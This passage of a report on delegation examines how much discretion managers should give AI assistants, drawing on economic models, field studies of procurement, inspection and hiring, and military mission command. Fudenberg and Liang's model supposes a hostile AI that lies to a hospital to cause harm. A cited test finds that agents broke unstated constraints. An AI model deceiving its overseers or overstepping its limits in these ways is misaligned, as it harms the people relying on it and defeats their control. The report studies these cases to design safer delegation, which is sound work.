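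The uniform model is also the standard example in Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of advice, so it is easy to calculate the expected loss when the manager asks for a report and then decides. With a bias of 10 days, the assistant can credibly report only whether the right number is above or below 30. The manager then chooses 65 or 15 days. When the right number is exactly 30, the assistant would like 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie on either side of that point. The expected loss is 0.031, three times the 0.010 of full discretion. With a bias of 30 days, no report is credible, so the manager gains nothing by asking.

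In a more general comparison of the two arrangements, Dessein (2002) found that a delegator does better by handing over the decision than by asking for a report, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the delegator worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Anesi and Seidmann use Dessein's model as their benchmark for full discretion, in which the delegate takes its preferred action in every state.

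The result applies only to reports the delegator cannot check. If the assistant can attach the restore logs, the manager can read the right number from them, and the only drawback of asking is the time it takes. The result also assumes the delegator can't commit to how it will use the report. Anesi and Seidmann point out that choosing a permitted set amounts to making that commitment, so discretion under the best cap does at least as well as advice in this model.

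### Initiative and loss of control

In Holmström's model, the delegate already knows the state. Usually someone has to work to find it out, and the amount of discretion affects how much work they do. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study this with a delegator and a delegate who both search for a good project. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right to decide but knows nothing about the options will approve whatever a reasonably trusted assistant proposes, so the assistant has the real authority.

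Suppose the manager's favourite project is worth 100 to the manager, and the assistant's favourite is worth 60 to the manager on average. The manager finds out about the projects with probability E and the assistant does with probability e. Ignoring the cost of searching, the manager expects

- 100E + 60(1 − E)e when the manager keeps the right to decide
- 60e + 100(1 − e)E when the assistant has it.

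The difference is 40Ee. Formal authority matters only when both parties know about the projects, because otherwise the one who knows prevails anyway. With equal effort, the manager always does better by keeping authority.

But effort won't be equal. An assistant who expects the manager to overrule it has less reason to search, and Aghion and Tirole show that giving it the right to decide raises its effort. With the figures above, if a busy manager finds out about the projects one time in five and the assistant half the time, the manager expects 44 by keeping authority. Handing it over is better if doing so raises the assistant's chance of finding out above 60 per cent. If the manager finds out half the time, keeping authority is worth 65, and handing it over is worth less however hard the assistant works.

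Open delegation is best suited to matters the delegator knows little about and has no time to study. Aghion and Tirole expect companies to keep decisions about their core business, which they know from experience. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the delegate can start without approval and the delegator can stop the work later at some loss. The delegator then intervenes only when stopping the work would make a large difference, which preserves part of the delegate's initiative. This arrangement requires reversible actions, so it suits moving files to cheaper storage but not deleting them.

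Limits can also encourage effort. In Ball and Gao's model, the delegate can put in effort to learn the state, and when the delegate's bias is small, the delegator does best by forbidding the action the delegate would choose without learning it. If a manager forbids everything from 50 to 70 days, a lazy assistant that would have settled for 60 has to find out whether the right number is high or low. The ban leaves the manager worse off when the right number is 60.

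Ball and Gao also find that for some costs of learning, the delegator prefers a delegate with a small bias to one with none. If both parties would choose the same action when uninformed, forbidding it to penalise ignorance hurts them both. With a small bias, their choices differ, so forbidding the delegate's choice hurts the delegator less.

Gerardi and colleagues show that limits can help even when both parties agree on the right action in all circumstances, because the delegate still bears the burden of its own effort. In their example, a chief executive asks a manager to open a branch and sets a minimum number of employees. The manager then works hard to attract customers, because otherwise the branch would probably have too few to keep its staff busy.

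These models differ on whether to widen or narrow discretion because they are based on different assumptions about why delegates make little effort. Widening discretion helps when the delegate fears being overruled, but if the problem is an easy option that requires no knowledge, it helps to narrow discretion instead. Field studies, rather than theory alone, can show which reason for low effort is more common in practice.

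### When the delegate's aims are unknown

All the calculations so far assume the delegator knows the bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, keeps the uniform states but lets the bias take any of several values, known only to the delegate. If the delegator dislikes large errors strongly enough, the best policy is the same cap for every delegate. Otherwise the delegator can gain by offering a choice between a moderate range and a wider one with a gap in the middle. The less biased delegates choose the wider one because they want to take low actions as well as high ones.

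With squared losses, the best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the assistant is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 30 days, the cap is about 79 days. This is closer to the 70 days that suits the biased assistant than to the 100 days that suits the unbiased one, because squaring gives more weight to the larger bias.

Two models from late 2025 apply this problem to AI. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital that asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of patients need the treatment and chooses which further facts about them to reveal to the AI. The AI reports how those facts relate to need, and the hospital treats any group in which, according to the report, at least half the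 patients need the treatment.

The AI wants either to help as much as possible or to do as much harm as possible, and the hospital can't tell which. A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to be consistent with the known share.

Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital reveals only a fact that picks out 10 per cent of all patients. The hospital gains at most 0.1, if everyone in that group needs treatment, and loses at most 0.1, if no one does. The AI can't get the other 90 per cent treated, because reporting that half of them need it would imply that at least 45 per cent of all patients do, not 30. The hospital has therefore limited its possible loss without knowing anything about the AI's reasoning.

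If α is the probability that the AI is hostile, revealing a fact that picks out a share q of patients is worth q(1 − 2α). A hospital should let the AI influence the full 30 per cent if it thinks the AI is more likely friendly than hostile, and should reveal nothing otherwise.

The middle course is more useful when need is closer to half, because the AI then has more ways to lie. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment and the hospital reveals a fact that divides them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. The hospital loses 0.6 if a hostile AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment when none do, and gains at most 0.4 from a friendly AI. If the hospital instead reveals a fact that picks out just under 20 per cent of patients, both the gain and the loss are limited to 0.2. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formula, the larger disclosure is best when α is below a third, the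 smaller one is best between a third and a half, and no disclosure is best above a half.

These thresholds assume that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good. If it did three times as much harm, the hospital in the first example should exclude the AI once α exceeded a quarter. The model also pairs each type of AI with the facts that suit it best, and in the baseline those facts could predict need perfectly. Most real facts predict need less well, so the actual gain or harm would usually be smaller than the model's figures.

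Holmström's biased delegate still chooses higher actions when higher actions are right, so the delegator benefits from its knowledge. But Fudenberg and Liang's hostile AI uses its knowledge against the delegator, so the delegator needs to limit how many cases it can affect. For the backup assistant, this would mean letting it decide for only a tenth of the projects, whatever cap applies to each.

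### Trusting an AI with everything or with one kind of task

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares how much a delegator must trust an AI to hand over every kind of decision with how much trust is needed to hand over only one kind. It assumes that both parties have consistent beliefs and choose whatever they expect to be best by their own values. The AI can differ from the delegator in its accuracy, its values and the options available to it.

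They start from a theorem by Dorst and colleagues for the case of shared values. A delegator should be willing to hand over every possible decision if and only if it totally trusts the AI's expectations. Formally, for any quantity X and threshold t,

𝔼[X | the AI expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

For example, if the manager learns that the AI expects a saving of at least $2,000, the manager must also expect at least $2,000, and the same must hold for every other quantity.

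Herrmann and colleagues then allow the AI's values to differ from the delegator's. They prove that the delegator should hand over every decision in a rich enough set only if it would adopt the AI's preferences on learning what the AI believes and values. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. The condition is close to requiring perfect alignment, which explains why an assistant can deserve wide discretion over storage without deserving it over everything the company does.

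Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice gives rain a 50 per cent chance and will have to accept or reject a bet on it. Her adviser will give rain either a 60 or a 40 per cent chance. Both forecasts are too timid, because it always rains after the first and never after the second. Whatever odds the bet offers, Alice should let the adviser decide, because its decisions are never worse than the ones she would make alone. But if she knew the forecast was 60 per cent, she would accept some bets that the adviser rejects, because she would know that rain was certain. Delegation can therefore be right even when the delegator would overrule some of the delegate's choices.

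A delegate's reach can matter even when its beliefs and values are identical to the delegator's. Alice has access to three boxes, each a gamble that she can accept or refuse, and Bob has access to the same three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice expects 0.67 on her own and 1.9 through Bob, so she would still gain if Bob charged a fee of 1. But greater reach also adds risk, because the delegate can do things that the delegator couldn't. An assistant with the password to the storage account can find better savings, but it can also delete everything.

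The scoring rule that Herrmann and colleagues propose for weighing these factors is less convincing than the theorems. In another example, a box contains one of four amounts: −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would not open it herself, because the average is negative. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, is more averse to risk than Alice, and charges $50. By this rule, Alice should hire him. But across the twelve equally likely cases, his decisions bring in an average of $23, less than his fee. The rule goes wrong because it counts avoided losses as gains, and it adds the fee to the $400 loss, which makes avoiding that loss look more valuable. A delegator would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

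### Where one dimension is too few

Holmström's model is a good fit for setting a number of days, because the manager can list every possible number without knowing which is right. It is not a good fit for an open task such as "cut the storage bill", because the manager often can't list the possible plans and so can't decide in advance which ones to permit.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits this situation better, because neither party can describe the projects when they decide who will have authority. A model by Armstrong and Vickers, described by Gerardi and colleagues, also fits better. In it, the delegate privately learns which projects are available and can carry out only those in the permitted set. A manager in this position has to permit plans by their features, such as "anything we can undo within a month", and accept that some good plans will fail the test.

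Plans also differ in many respects, such as savings, delay, risk of loss and breaches of confidence. These can't all be measured on one scale, and the assistant may share the manager's view of some while caring too little about others. Setting a separate limit on each is simple but may not be best. Anesi and Seidmann describe a two-dimensional model by Koessler and Martimort in which the delegate's bias differs between the dimensions. In that model, the delegator does best by distorting both choices, and the delegate never gets the action it would like in either dimension.

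The squared loss also simplifies. It makes small errors nearly harmless and lets large errors on one occasion average out against good results on others. Deleting the only copy of a contract doesn't average out, and a plan that includes the deletion can be otherwise almost identical to one that doesn't. Because this small difference in the plan produces a large difference in the loss, no continuous range of permitted actions can reliably separate the two plans.

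In Holmström's model, a cap limits the harm from the delegate's bias because the cap applies to the quantity the two parties disagree about. A delegator should therefore check that this is true in their own case before using the formulas to choose a limit.

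## Evidence from organisations that widened or narrowed discretion

In Holmström's model, a delegator who knows the delegate's bias can calculate how much discretion to allow. Governments and companies rarely know how biased their staff are, but they sometimes change what staff may decide. Economists have used these changes to measure how discretion affects prices, pollution and staff turnover. Discretion helped in some cases and did harm in others, even when the work was similar.

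### Two governments that gave their buyers more freedom

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought supplies such as paper and pens for government offices, and normally needed a monitor in another department to approve their spending. The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the monitor could demand. Other officers could earn a bonus for good prices, and some were given both the extra authority and the chance to earn a bonus.

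More authority alone reduced prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Authority helped most where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where the monitor didn't, presumably because a bonus can't do much for an officer who is waiting for someone else's signature. Officers with more authority also spent more time on procurement, which fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that delegates make more effort when they have the right to decide.

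Hungary also gave its buyers more freedom, with worse results. Its agencies had awarded most contracts by open auction, in which any qualified firm can bid. A 2011 reform let them instead invite at least three firms of their choice if they estimated a contract's value at less than 25 million forints, or about $90,000. In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) examined about 51,000 non-construction contracts from 2009 to 2014. The share awarded by invitation rose from about 3.5 per cent before the reform to more than half afterwards.

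The agencies themselves estimate a contract's value before they choose a procedure. After the reform, a large cluster of estimates appeared just under the limit. Contracts below the limit cost 9 per cent more, relative to the estimate, than those above it, and went to firms about 32 per cent less productive.

These differences exaggerate the effect of discretion, because agencies that shrink a contract to avoid an auction probably differ from agencies that don't. Szucs corrected for this by comparing open auctions before and after the reform at different contract values, which shows what kinds of contracts had left the auctions. After this correction, discretion raises prices by 6 to 8 per cent and lowers the winning firm's productivity by 10 to 12 per cent, depending on the method.

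Szucs also found that agencies would sacrifice 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to avoid an auction when one of the firms had political connections. This is the best evidence in the study that agencies wanted discretion partly to do favours, since a wish to avoid paperwork would apply equally to contracts without a connected firm. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also finds that discretion raises prices and leads agencies to choose less productive firms.

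A weakness of the price result is that Szucs measures the price against the agency's own estimate. An agency that understated a contract's value to get under the limit would seem to overpay even if the price was fair. But this would not explain why the winning firms were less productive.

Szucs's simulations favour keeping some discretion, with the best limit at around 6 million forints, or about $21,000. The reason is how agencies respond to the limit, rather than what the buyers know. Agencies with the least productive contractors are especially keen to avoid auctions, so a low limit leads them to make their contracts smaller, and less public money goes to those contractors.

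Later work partly supports the Hungarian findings. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied Czech construction contracts around two changes to similar limits, in 2012 and 2016, and also found contracts bunching at the limits. However, *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes* (2023), which compares countries, finds no link between the legal rules on discretion and average procurement costs. It finds higher prices where officials restrict discretion more in practice, especially in countries with more effective governments. Capable administrations may pay more when they restrict their buyers' discretion, or governments may impose more restrictions where prices are already high.

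### Choosing where to inspect

A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which factories to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, so its staff could not choose which plants in that group received them.

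The experiment began in August 2009 with 960 plants, half of them in the group with extra inspections. In the previous year, the plants had averaged just over one inspection, and about four in ten had received fewer than the rules required. Duflo and colleagues report in a supplement that 82 per cent of the plants completed the final survey. Most of the others had closed, but closures were no more common in the group with extra inspections. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in.

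Doubling the inspections only slightly increased compliance with pollution limits. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, which suggested that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When it could choose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

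The factor of three depends on the model, which assumes that the regulator wants to reduce pollution. The pattern of visits doesn't prove that assumption, because inspectors looking for bribes might also prefer the dirtiest plants. The finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators is more secure, because it doesn't depend on the regulator's motives.

Regulators can also have discretion over penalties. Kang and Silveira used a period of stricter enforcement in California to estimate why water regulators punished similar violations differently. Most of the variation came from differences in the polluters' compliance costs, and little came from the regulators' own preferences. They estimate that if regulators had to ignore such differences, enforcement would be more expensive and the polluters whose violations do the most harm would comply less.

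Discretion over a measurement is more dangerous than discretion over what to measure. Pierce and Snyder studied car emissions tests in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. When the state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately. The results also dropped off abruptly at the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors were adjusting them to let cars pass. The Gujarat regulator chose which plants to test, and even a bad choice produced a pollution reading that others could use. An inspector who alters the reading removes the evidence anyone would need to notice the problem.

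### Managers who overrule a test

Sometimes a delegate has to choose between a formal recommendation and their own judgement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated each applicant's potential as green (highest), yellow or red (lowest). They encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

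The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the companies paid for training that often took several weeks. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer, so it contained useful information.

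To find out whether the managers improved on it, Hoffman and colleagues modelled a manager's payoff from hiring applicant i as

(1 − k)aᵢ + kbᵢ,

where a is the applicant's value to the company, b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby, and k is the weight the manager gives it. A manager may also give weight to b by mistake, for example by reading too much into an interview.

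The manager also has private but imperfect information about a. Managers overrule the test more often when they know more or when k is higher. If k is zero, the managers who overrule the test most are the best informed, so their hires should turn out better. If their hires turn out worse, bias or error must be part of the reason.

Hoffman and colleagues therefore measured how often each manager overruled the test. They counted every pair in which the manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired, then divided the total by the highest number possible. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 pairs. Hiring all five yellows would have made 50, the maximum, so the manager's rate is 28 per cent. The average in the data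 was 22 per cent.

The sample with test scores covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers facing similar applicants. The companies that recorded output per hour provided no sign that these managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for better work.

Discretion was not randomly assigned in this study, and the data do not include job offers. If the green applicants had all turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear in the data to have overruled the test. Unattractive workplaces could therefore have both more apparent exceptions and higher turnover. Hoffman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they can't eliminate it.

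Even if the result is right, companies shouldn't necessarily forbid every exception, since some may rest on real knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a company could limit how many exceptions each manager makes. Such a limit resembles the cap in Holmström's model, but it restricts the number of departures from a recommendation rather than the size of an action.

### Autonomy in the civil service

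Rasul and Rogger's *Management of bureaucrats and public service delivery* (2013) compared organisations in the Nigerian civil service that gave their staff different amounts of autonomy. It used independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects and a survey of management in the 63 organisations responsible for them. Organisations that scored one standard deviation higher on autonomy, a typical difference between organisations, had an 18 per cent higher project completion rate. Those that scored one standard deviation higher on the use of incentives and monitoring had a 14 per cent lower rate.

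Rasul, Rogger and Williams, in *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, also found this pattern in Ghana. Across more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations, organisations completed more when staff had more discretion, and less when they used more incentives and monitoring.

The Ghanaian result makes it less likely that the Nigerian one was a fluke, but both are correlations. An organisation with able staff may trust them with more decisions and also finish more projects. An organisation whose projects are failing may respond by watching its staff more closely, which would make monitoring seem harmful even if it helped. The Punjab experiment is stronger evidence that autonomy can improve results, because the researchers decided who received autonomy.

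### What separates the cases

The Hungarian findings fit well with the expectation that discretion works when delegates have useful local information, have no private interests in the decision, and produce results that others can check. Politically connected firms gave agencies a reason to want discretion, and the agencies set the estimates that determined whether they got it. The other cases fit less well. Much of the difference between them comes from who or what would have decided if the delegate hadn't.

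| Setting | What the delegate knew | Private interests | Alternative to discretion | Effect of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies in Punjab | Local prices and sellers | Possible | A monitor who might delay approval | Prices fell by 9 per cent |
| Public contracts in Hungary | Suppliers' reputations | Favours to connected firms | An open auction | Prices rose by 6 to 8 per cent |
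| Inspections in Gujarat | Rough signs of pollution | Not measured | Random selection | Three times the reduction in pollution, in simulations |
| Hiring in 15 companies | Impressions from interviews and CVs | Hard to separate from mistakes | A test that predicted how long workers would stay | Managers who overruled the test more had hires who left sooner |

The gains in Punjab were larger where the monitor was slow, so the experiment mainly shows the value of removing an obstacle. If the monitors had been quick and careful, giving officers the same authority might have achieved little. Local information does not explain much of the gain, because a monitor could also have learned what a box of paper costs.

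In Gujarat, too, discretion helped without good information. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the regulator knew little about how much plants polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Its choices were still better than random selection, because random selection uses no information at all. The regulator might have done worse than a formula based on reliable pollution readings, just as the hiring managers did worse when they departed from a useful test.

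The hiring study also fits poorly with the idea that checking makes discretion safe. The companies could see how long every worker stayed but, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, a company looking at a single low-scoring hire can't tell whether the manager knew something the test missed. Seeing a pattern requires comparing many decisions by the same manager with those of other managers, so checkable results help only if someone collects and uses them.

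Private interests are the hardest condition to reconcile with the Nigerian evidence. IGC (2014), a policy brief on the Nigerian research, reports that autonomy was more strongly linked to project completion in organisations where more staff said they had seen corrupt practices. If corrupt staff abuse discretion, the link should be weaker there. One possible explanation is that the corruption was among the superiors who would otherwise have made or approved the decisions, in which case autonomy would take decisions away from the people most likely to abuse them. The brief's correlation can't confirm this, but it would match Punjab, where the problem was in the supervision.

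Before narrowing a delegate's discretion, a delegator should ask what will replace the delegate's judgment and how good the resulting decisions will be. A supervisor, or whoever writes a rule, may have worse information or motives than the delegate.

### Holding on to decisions at a cost

Delegators may also keep decisions for reasons unrelated to results. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with a laboratory game based on Aghion and Tirole's model and played for money. One participant could keep the right to decide or hand it to another, and both then chose how much to spend on information.

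Participants often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by handing it over. Those who had it spent more on information than was profitable, while many of those without it spent less than was in their own interest. Keeping control therefore cost delegators money, both because they overspent and because their delegates contributed too little.

These participants might have been averse to risk or misjudged what the other person would do. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate such reasons from a liking for control. Each delegator stated the minimum effort they would require from the delegate before handing over the decision. The delegator should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over when the delegate's effort is exactly that minimum.

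Keeping the decision and handing it over each amount to a lottery with known chances of different payments. Later in the experiment, the same people put a value on both lotteries when neither involved making a decision. If they cared only about the payments, the two values should have been equal. But most people valued the lottery from handing over the decision more highly, on average by about 17 per cent. They had therefore demanded extra money to give up control. Risk aversion can't explain the difference, because it would affect both of a person's valuations.

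The participants were strangers playing for modest sums, so the 17 per cent may not apply to a manager and a trusted colleague. Still, a manager who is uneasy about leaving a plan to an assistant may be reacting more to losing control than to any risk in the plan, and could check by asking what would go wrong and how serious it would be.

Delegators outside the laboratory don't always keep too much control. Szucs estimates that Hungary's parliament set its limit about four times too high. One difference from the laboratory is that parliament had never chosen the suppliers itself, so it wasn't giving up its own decisions. A liking for control may matter most when delegators hand over choices they used to make themselves.

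Delegates may like control too. A hiring manager who can overrule a test may do so because they like deciding, even when they have no information to add to the score. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, this could not be distinguished from bias or overconfidence.

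## Writing the instruction: what to fix and what to leave open

A delegator rarely has to allow the same amount of discretion over every part of a task. An instruction can be closed about the object and open about the method. For example, the manager can name the exact folders the assistant may work on and still let it choose how to save money on them.

Many people who use AI agents seem to settle on one general level of freedom instead. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers and found that the freedom they gave their coding agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Differences in the software they worked on may explain some of this, but personal habit probably explains part of it too.

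### Deciding point by point

Whoever knows more about a point should usually decide it. The assistant can read the access logs and compare the provider's prices, so it is better placed to choose the method. The manager knows about the audit and next year's budget, so the manager should specify which records must be kept and how much to save. When both know something relevant, the manager can set a range, as with the cap on storage days, and let the assistant choose within it.

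The manager should also ask whether the assistant could undo a mistake and whether anyone would notice it. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility and verifiability as separate characteristics of a task, but they matter most in combination for the person writing the instruction. A point is safe to leave open only if someone will check the result while a mistake can still be undone. Suppose the assistant damages a file while compressing it. The damage is harmless if somebody opens the new copy while the original still exists, but permanent if nobody opens it until the original is gone.

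Some points take longer to specify than others. The manager would need an hour to compare storage prices, but can forbid permanent deletion in one sentence. Other points are hard to put into words because they depend on taste. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such tasks need repeated feedback from a person, so the delegator does better to ask for a sample than to try to describe the result in full.

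A rough calculation can combine these considerations. Fixing a point is worthwhile if

pL > c + e,

where p is the chance that the delegate would make a choice the delegator objects to, L is the loss from that choice, c is the cost of writing the line, and e is the expected loss from fixing the point wrongly.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the assistant would permanently delete something worth $50,000. Leaving deletion open then has an expected cost of $500. Forbidding it takes a minute of the manager's time and gives up perhaps $100 in savings, so the manager should forbid it. Now suppose the assistant would choose the wrong type of storage one time in ten, and a bad choice costs $600. Leaving that choice open has an expected cost of $60. Making the choice would take the manager an hour, which costs $80, and the manager would still choose badly one time in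 four, which adds an expected $150. The manager should therefore leave this choice to the assistant.

The least certain of these numbers is p, but its exact value often hardly matters. In this example, forbidding deletion is worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is more than about one in 500.

Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that delegators trust a delegate's separate abilities rather than the delegate as a whole. This claim helps with estimating p, and it also suggests what to write when the delegator doubts one of those abilities.

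| Ability in doubt | What the manager can fix |
|---|---|
| Finding a plan | The method, or a short list of methods |
| Choosing between plans | The rule for choosing, or the manager makes the choice |
| Persisting with the plan | Intermediate targets and dates |
| Securing resources | The budget, tools and access, in advance |
| Checking its own work | Another person to do the checking |

Success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at another. The information systems researcher Jonny Holmström (not the economist behind the delegation model) makes this argument about AI in business processes in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026). He builds on a field experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4. GPT-4 made them faster and better at some tasks but less accurate at another that looked similar. It is now far behind the best models, so the tasks it failed at no longer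 matter much, but it may well still be hard to guess from the outside where a model's weak spots are.

### Military orders that state a purpose

Armies have long needed orders that remain useful after the plan fails. The Prussian army developed such orders in the nineteenth century, after Napoleon defeated it, because commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. US Army regulations of 1905 required officers to stress the object of an order and "leave open the means to be employed".

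Under the U.S. Army's current doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), a commander issues a mission order that tells subordinates what result to achieve and lets them decide how. The order covers the situation, the unit's mission, the tasks of each subordinate unit, and only the instructions needed for coordination. Each task includes who, what, when, where and why, with the most emphasis on why.

The commander also writes a statement of intent, usually no longer than a brief paragraph. It explains the operation's broader purpose and describes the end state, the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. It may also name a few key tasks that the whole force must perform. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, because they will need it when the rest of the order no longer fits the situation.

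The doctrine includes a Civil War example. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army, push as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the resources there. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it as early as possible. Sherman replied within days with a plan and said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. The reply let Grant check, before the campaign began, that Sherman understood his part in the overall strategy.

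Mission orders fix some parts of a plan in more detail than others. In an air assault, the order fixes the flight and landing in detail because they need precise timing, while the plan for moving on the ground afterwards needs less detail. How much to fix also depends on how many other people rely on that part of the plan. The assistant can compress files in any order, but if the finance team runs its reports from those files on the first of each month, the manager should fix the dates when the files must be available.

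Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation. If there is time, they contact the commander with a recommendation. If there isn't, they should act within the commander's intent and report afterwards. Such urgency is common in combat but rare in managing storage bills, where a good opportunity will usually still be there tomorrow.

Officers can work from such short orders because they share years of training. Stewart's article, also titled *Mission Command* (2009), cites the defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who compare a commander's intent to an iceberg. The written order is the visible tip, and a much larger body of personal, military and cultural expectations lies below it. A general with long experience of multinational forces told researchers that coalitions tend to fall back on detailed orders because some members are uneasy with mission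 command (Stewart, 2009).

A manager who copies the short order without the shared background will therefore leave out too much. Stewart describes a study by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Klein sorted their content into seven kinds, and officers included "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid, least often. Australian officers also rated anti-goals least important. Officers may be able to leave these out because their colleagues already know what to avoid. An AI assistant new to the company doesn't know about the audit, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, agents often broke constraints that the instruction omitted.

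### How often subordinates do what the commander expected

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and behavioural scientist, tested how well statements of intent work. Four battalion commanders each wrote an order for an exercise, and four company commanders under each wrote their own orders in response. Shattuck then gave everyone two unexpected situations. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected his subordinates to do, then judged their decisions.

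The battalion commanders found that the decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53 per cent. The researchers rejected six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was thinking along the right lines. This left 11 matches, or 34 per cent. Company commanders who had served longer under the same superior did not appear to do any better.

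Stewart objects that this method tests whether subordinates found one particular solution, when an intent statement can also set a boundary within which several solutions are acceptable. The three decisions that the battalion commanders accepted despite the differences support his objection. Counting them as successes, but leaving out the lucky decisions, gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Some of the 15 decisions that didn't match may also have been acceptable, but nobody asked the commanders.

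For open delegation, the boundary is the better standard, because a manager who wants exactly the expected plan should write it down. But the study gives delegators good reason to doubt that they have made themselves clear, and they can borrow its method to check. Before work starts, the manager could ask the assistant what it would do if half the finished projects turned out to be in use, or if it reached the target in the first week. The answers would expose a misunderstanding with little effort.

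Delegates can also differ over which part of an order matters most. Stewart cites a survey in which 30 British and 30 American officers chose the most important of three parts: the assigned task, its purpose and the higher commander's intent. More than 80 per cent of the British officers chose the intent and none chose the task, while about 30 per cent of the Americans chose the task. A delegator should therefore state which part takes priority if two conflict.

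### Choosing the level of detail each time

A mission order suits people who can fill in the plan from training. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people supervise automated machines, wanted supervisors to have a similar choice about how much of the plan to specify. In 2007 they described "delegation interfaces", modelled on a sports team's playbook. Because the players already know their parts, a coach can call a play by name alone or also change what one player does.

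The software stores each play as a hierarchy of tasks, with alternative ways of doing each one. A supervisor of several unmanned aircraft could order them to search an area and leave everything else to the software. The supervisor could also go further down the hierarchy and fix one aircraft's route or the time of arrival, and the software would plan the rest around that.

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among the supervisor's workload, the machine's unpredictability, and their joint competence, meaning how well the two perform together across different situations. At a given level of competence, the supervisor can reduce the workload only by accepting more unpredictability, since the machine makes every decision the supervisor gives up. Better software can reduce both workload and unpredictability, but the supervisor still has to choose between them. The best balance also changes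 during the work, so Miller and Parasuraman wanted the supervisor to be able to choose again each time.

Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple version in 2005, in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They performed best when they could both call automated plays and steer robots by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload. In a further experiment, more flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight.

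A likely reason is that choosing the level of detail takes attention too. A manager with one assistant has time to think about each point of an instruction, but someone who directs thirty agents will do better with a few standard instructions, each written carefully once.

### A goal with limits and conditions for stopping

Recent advice on AI agents favours stating the goal, setting explicit limits and listing the events that should make the agent stop. Jonny Holmström calls his version a delegation contract, an internal record of what an AI system may do, with no legal force. The contract states the purpose, the system's permissions, the evidence it needs before it acts, the events that require it to hand a case to a person, how independently it may work, and when the organisation must approve the arrangement again.

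In Holmström's main example, an AI system answers customers' billing questions. It may send a standard reply about an invoice if the invoice matches the company's ledger and the reply uses approved wording. It must stop if the records conflict, the customer mentions hardship, or there is a sign of fraud. It may never waive a fee. Holmström proposes this contract but reports no trial of it.

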